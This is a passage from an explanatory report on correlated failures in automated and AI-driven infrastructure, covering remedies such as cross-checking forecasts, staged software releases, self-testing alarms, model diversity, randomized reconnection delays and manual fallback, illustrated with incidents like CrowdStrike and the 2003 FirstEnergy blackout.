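Analysts can also look for systems that fail on the same days more often than chance would explain. Suppose 100 controllers each fail on 20 days out of 1,000. Two unrelated controllers will share 0.4 failure days on average, so a pair that shares five deserves investigation. Three shared days are weaker evidence, because about 31 of the 4,950 pairs would share at least three by chance.

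Two controllers may fail on the same days because they have the same supplier or because both work poorly in hot weather. Comparing only days with similar weather can help separate these explanations, but it leaves less data.

Small errors happen every day, so they provide more data than complete failures. An analyst could compare the size of the errors in each controller's demand forecasts, much as Garg and colleagues compared weather models. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) propose monitoring an AI system's data, models and decisions together, because a problem that affects several of them may look minor in each one. They present this as a research topic and report no measurements.

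Records can't reveal a shared cause that has never occurred, and joint failures are so rare that several years of records may include none. Records from ordinary days can also understate how closely systems are linked in extreme conditions. For example, all ten weather models underestimated the Texas freeze.

### Comparing sources before acting

A controller with two independent forecasts can detect that one is wrong, but it needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. It could choose the action that would cost less if it proved mistaken. If filling the tower unnecessarily costs $50 and running dry costs $20,000, filling is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing the water exceeds 0.25 percent, so the controller should fill the tower if either forecast predicts heat. A trader has no cheap option, because selling on false news and waiting on true news can both be expensive.

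The sources must also be independent, and different brand names don't guarantee that. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues' comparison of weather forecasts gives some measured evidence that independence helps.

Xing and Lin suggest that an AI system should check its conclusions by independent methods and ask for human help when a model is uncertain. But a model can be confident and wrong, especially if its input looks normal. They acknowledge that extra checks need more computing, energy and equipment, and propose running fewer checks when risk is low. This could fail badly if the system judges the risk from the same data it used to reach its conclusions. For example, a false forecast of mild weather would make the evening look safe, so the controller would stop checking when checks were most needed.

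### Local clocks and earlier values

If a feed fails, a system can use its own equipment or the last known good value. A local clock that drifts by one part in ten billion is off by 0.36 microseconds after an hour and 8.6 microseconds after a day. Even after a day, it would be more accurate than the GPS receivers that accepted the faulty correction in 2016, which were off by about 13 microseconds. Better clocks cost more, and they help only if the receiver rejects the faulty data.

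A system can keep running on the last trusted value, such as Cloudflare's previous file, but an old value can look current, as it did on FirstEnergy's screens. The system should display the value's age and stop using it after a set time. However, if ten controllers all discard old data after 48 hours, they will change their behavior at the same time.

Clock drift is easy to measure, but choosing the best time to discard an old value usually requires engineering judgement.

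### Releasing changes in stages

A supplier can send a new file or model to a few customers first, watch for problems, and then expand the release. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 0.1 percent of the computers that crashed, it would have stopped about 8,000 machines instead of more than 8 million.

The first group to receive an update has to be large enough to expose a fault. If an update crashes one computer in 1,000 during its first hour, a group of 100 has a 90 percent chance of showing no crashes. With 3,000 computers, the chance falls to 5 percent. Even a large group won't reveal a fault that depends on a later date or unusual weather. A pump controller update that fails in heat waves could pass every stage in April and then fail everywhere in July.

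Staged release also delays useful changes. A security company that waits a day between stages leaves most customers without protection against a new attack for that day.

Automatically restoring the old version shortens an outage if the software that does this still works. CrowdStrike's file crashed many computers before they could download a correction, so a recovery program would have had to run before the file loaded. The old version must also still exist. AWS's clean-up program deleted a plan that was in use.

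The Bank of England expects critical suppliers to plan for a failed change before making it, for example by preparing to reverse it. Cloudflare recovered after restoring an earlier file, which supports this approach, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how many outages staged releases prevent.

### Alarms that report their own failure

A monitoring system can send a test alarm every minute to a separate device, which alerts staff if it doesn't arrive. The test alarm must pass through the whole alarm system, because a frozen program can still appear to be running. FirstEnergy's startup checks found every process running while the alarm program was frozen. The separate device also needs its own power supply and software.

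Messages sometimes get lost for harmless reasons. If this happens to one in 10,000, a device that expects a message every minute and reacts to each missing one will give a false alarm about once a week. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would almost eliminate these false alarms, provided the losses are independent, but would delay a real warning by two minutes.

In 2003 this would have alerted FirstEnergy's staff at about 14:17, 48 minutes before the first of its three 345-kV lines tripped, though they might still have failed to act in time. The remedy is cheap and the 2003 blackout is a strong argument for it, but a measured reduction in failures would be stronger evidence than one incident.

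### Using different models and methods

Using different models can reduce joint failures even if some of the models are less accurate. Suppose ten utilities all use the best available model, each typically misjudges demand by 100 MW, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Their combined error is typically 800 MW. If they instead use a mixture of models with a typical error of 110 MW and a correlation of 0.3, the combined error falls to about 669 MW. At that correlation, the mixture gives the region a smaller combined error until the typical individual error exceeds about 132 MW.

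But each utility's own error would be larger, so it has little reason to give up the best model. A regulator or grid operator may have to pay some utilities to choose a different one, or charge utilities for the reserves needed to cover their shared errors.

Variety has the best experimental support of these remedies, though the results are mixed. Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment and in its repetition with AI coding agents, but it did worse than the best single model on the Colombian law questions. Variety is therefore worth testing on a particular task before anyone pays for it.

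Companies can also run the same service on several suppliers at once. Form3 told The Paypers that its system runs on several clouds so that payments can continue if one has trouble. Form3 pays for more capacity than it would need on one cloud, and a faulty release of its own software could still reach every cloud.

### Different limits and random delays

Random delays can keep systems from acting at the same time without requiring them to communicate. Suppose data centers using 3,800 MW have switched to backup power, and power stations have reduced their output to match. If all the data centers return to the grid at once, demand jumps by 3,800 MW. If random delays spread their return evenly over 30 minutes, demand rises by about 127 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond.

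If each data center picks its own time at random, the return will be less even. With forty sites of 95 MW each, there is roughly an 80 percent chance that at least four choose the same minute, adding 380 MW or more. A coordinator could prevent this by assigning times, but the sites would then depend on the coordinator and the network it uses.

After a brief voltage dip, data centers that disconnected can restore the balance between supply and demand by returning quickly, because power stations are still producing electricity for them. PJM's proposed rule therefore requires most of the load to return within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Randomly delaying the return is more useful after a longer interruption, when generation has already fallen, but it makes data centers burn fuel for an average of 15 extra minutes in this example.

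Giving machines different limits works best when the first reactions relieve the problem, as when demand disconnects because of low voltage. When the voltage is too high, each disconnection raises it further, so different limits might slow a cascade without stopping it. Different limits also place more of the burden on the sites that react first.

The arithmetic shows why random delays smooth demand, but the best length of delay depends on the grid and is largely an engineering judgement. Dominion's experience in June 2025 is some evidence that changing settings can help.

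### Running in isolation and by hand

A region that can disconnect from a failing network may keep its own services running, but it needs enough local generation, a way to reduce demand quickly, and controls that work without the wider network. Most of Italy's grid survived separation in 1993 but not in 2003, so disconnecting does not guarantee that a region will keep running.

Isolation is expensive because the local equipment may sit idle most of the year. A town might need a generator for its pump and a local backup for an AI controller that normally runs in the cloud. The backup might be a smaller, less accurate model or a simple rule, such as filling the water tower every night.

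A permanently isolated grid can't share reserves with its neighbors, and in Brummitt and colleagues' model, a few connections make large cascades less common. A grid that normally stays connected but can separate in an emergency keeps much of this benefit. Its operators still have to decide when to disconnect, and doing so too early could deprive neighboring grids of power they need.

Manual operation gives staff another option when software or communications fail, as it did in Italy in 2003. It requires people who can operate the equipment, and their skills may fade as automation improves. Regular practice takes working time and can cause mistakes, and the case for it rests mainly on engineering judgement.

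A drill in one town can also miss a shortage of staff. Suppose ten towns rely on the same two technicians, and each town takes one technician an hour. Every town could pass its own drill, but in a joint failure the last two would wait four hours for a technician.

Customers may need a manual alternative too. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Central Bank said preparing for AI-powered attacks should include telling bank customers to hold "sufficient cash". People need to have this cash before a payment outage, because the same failure may stop the cash machines.
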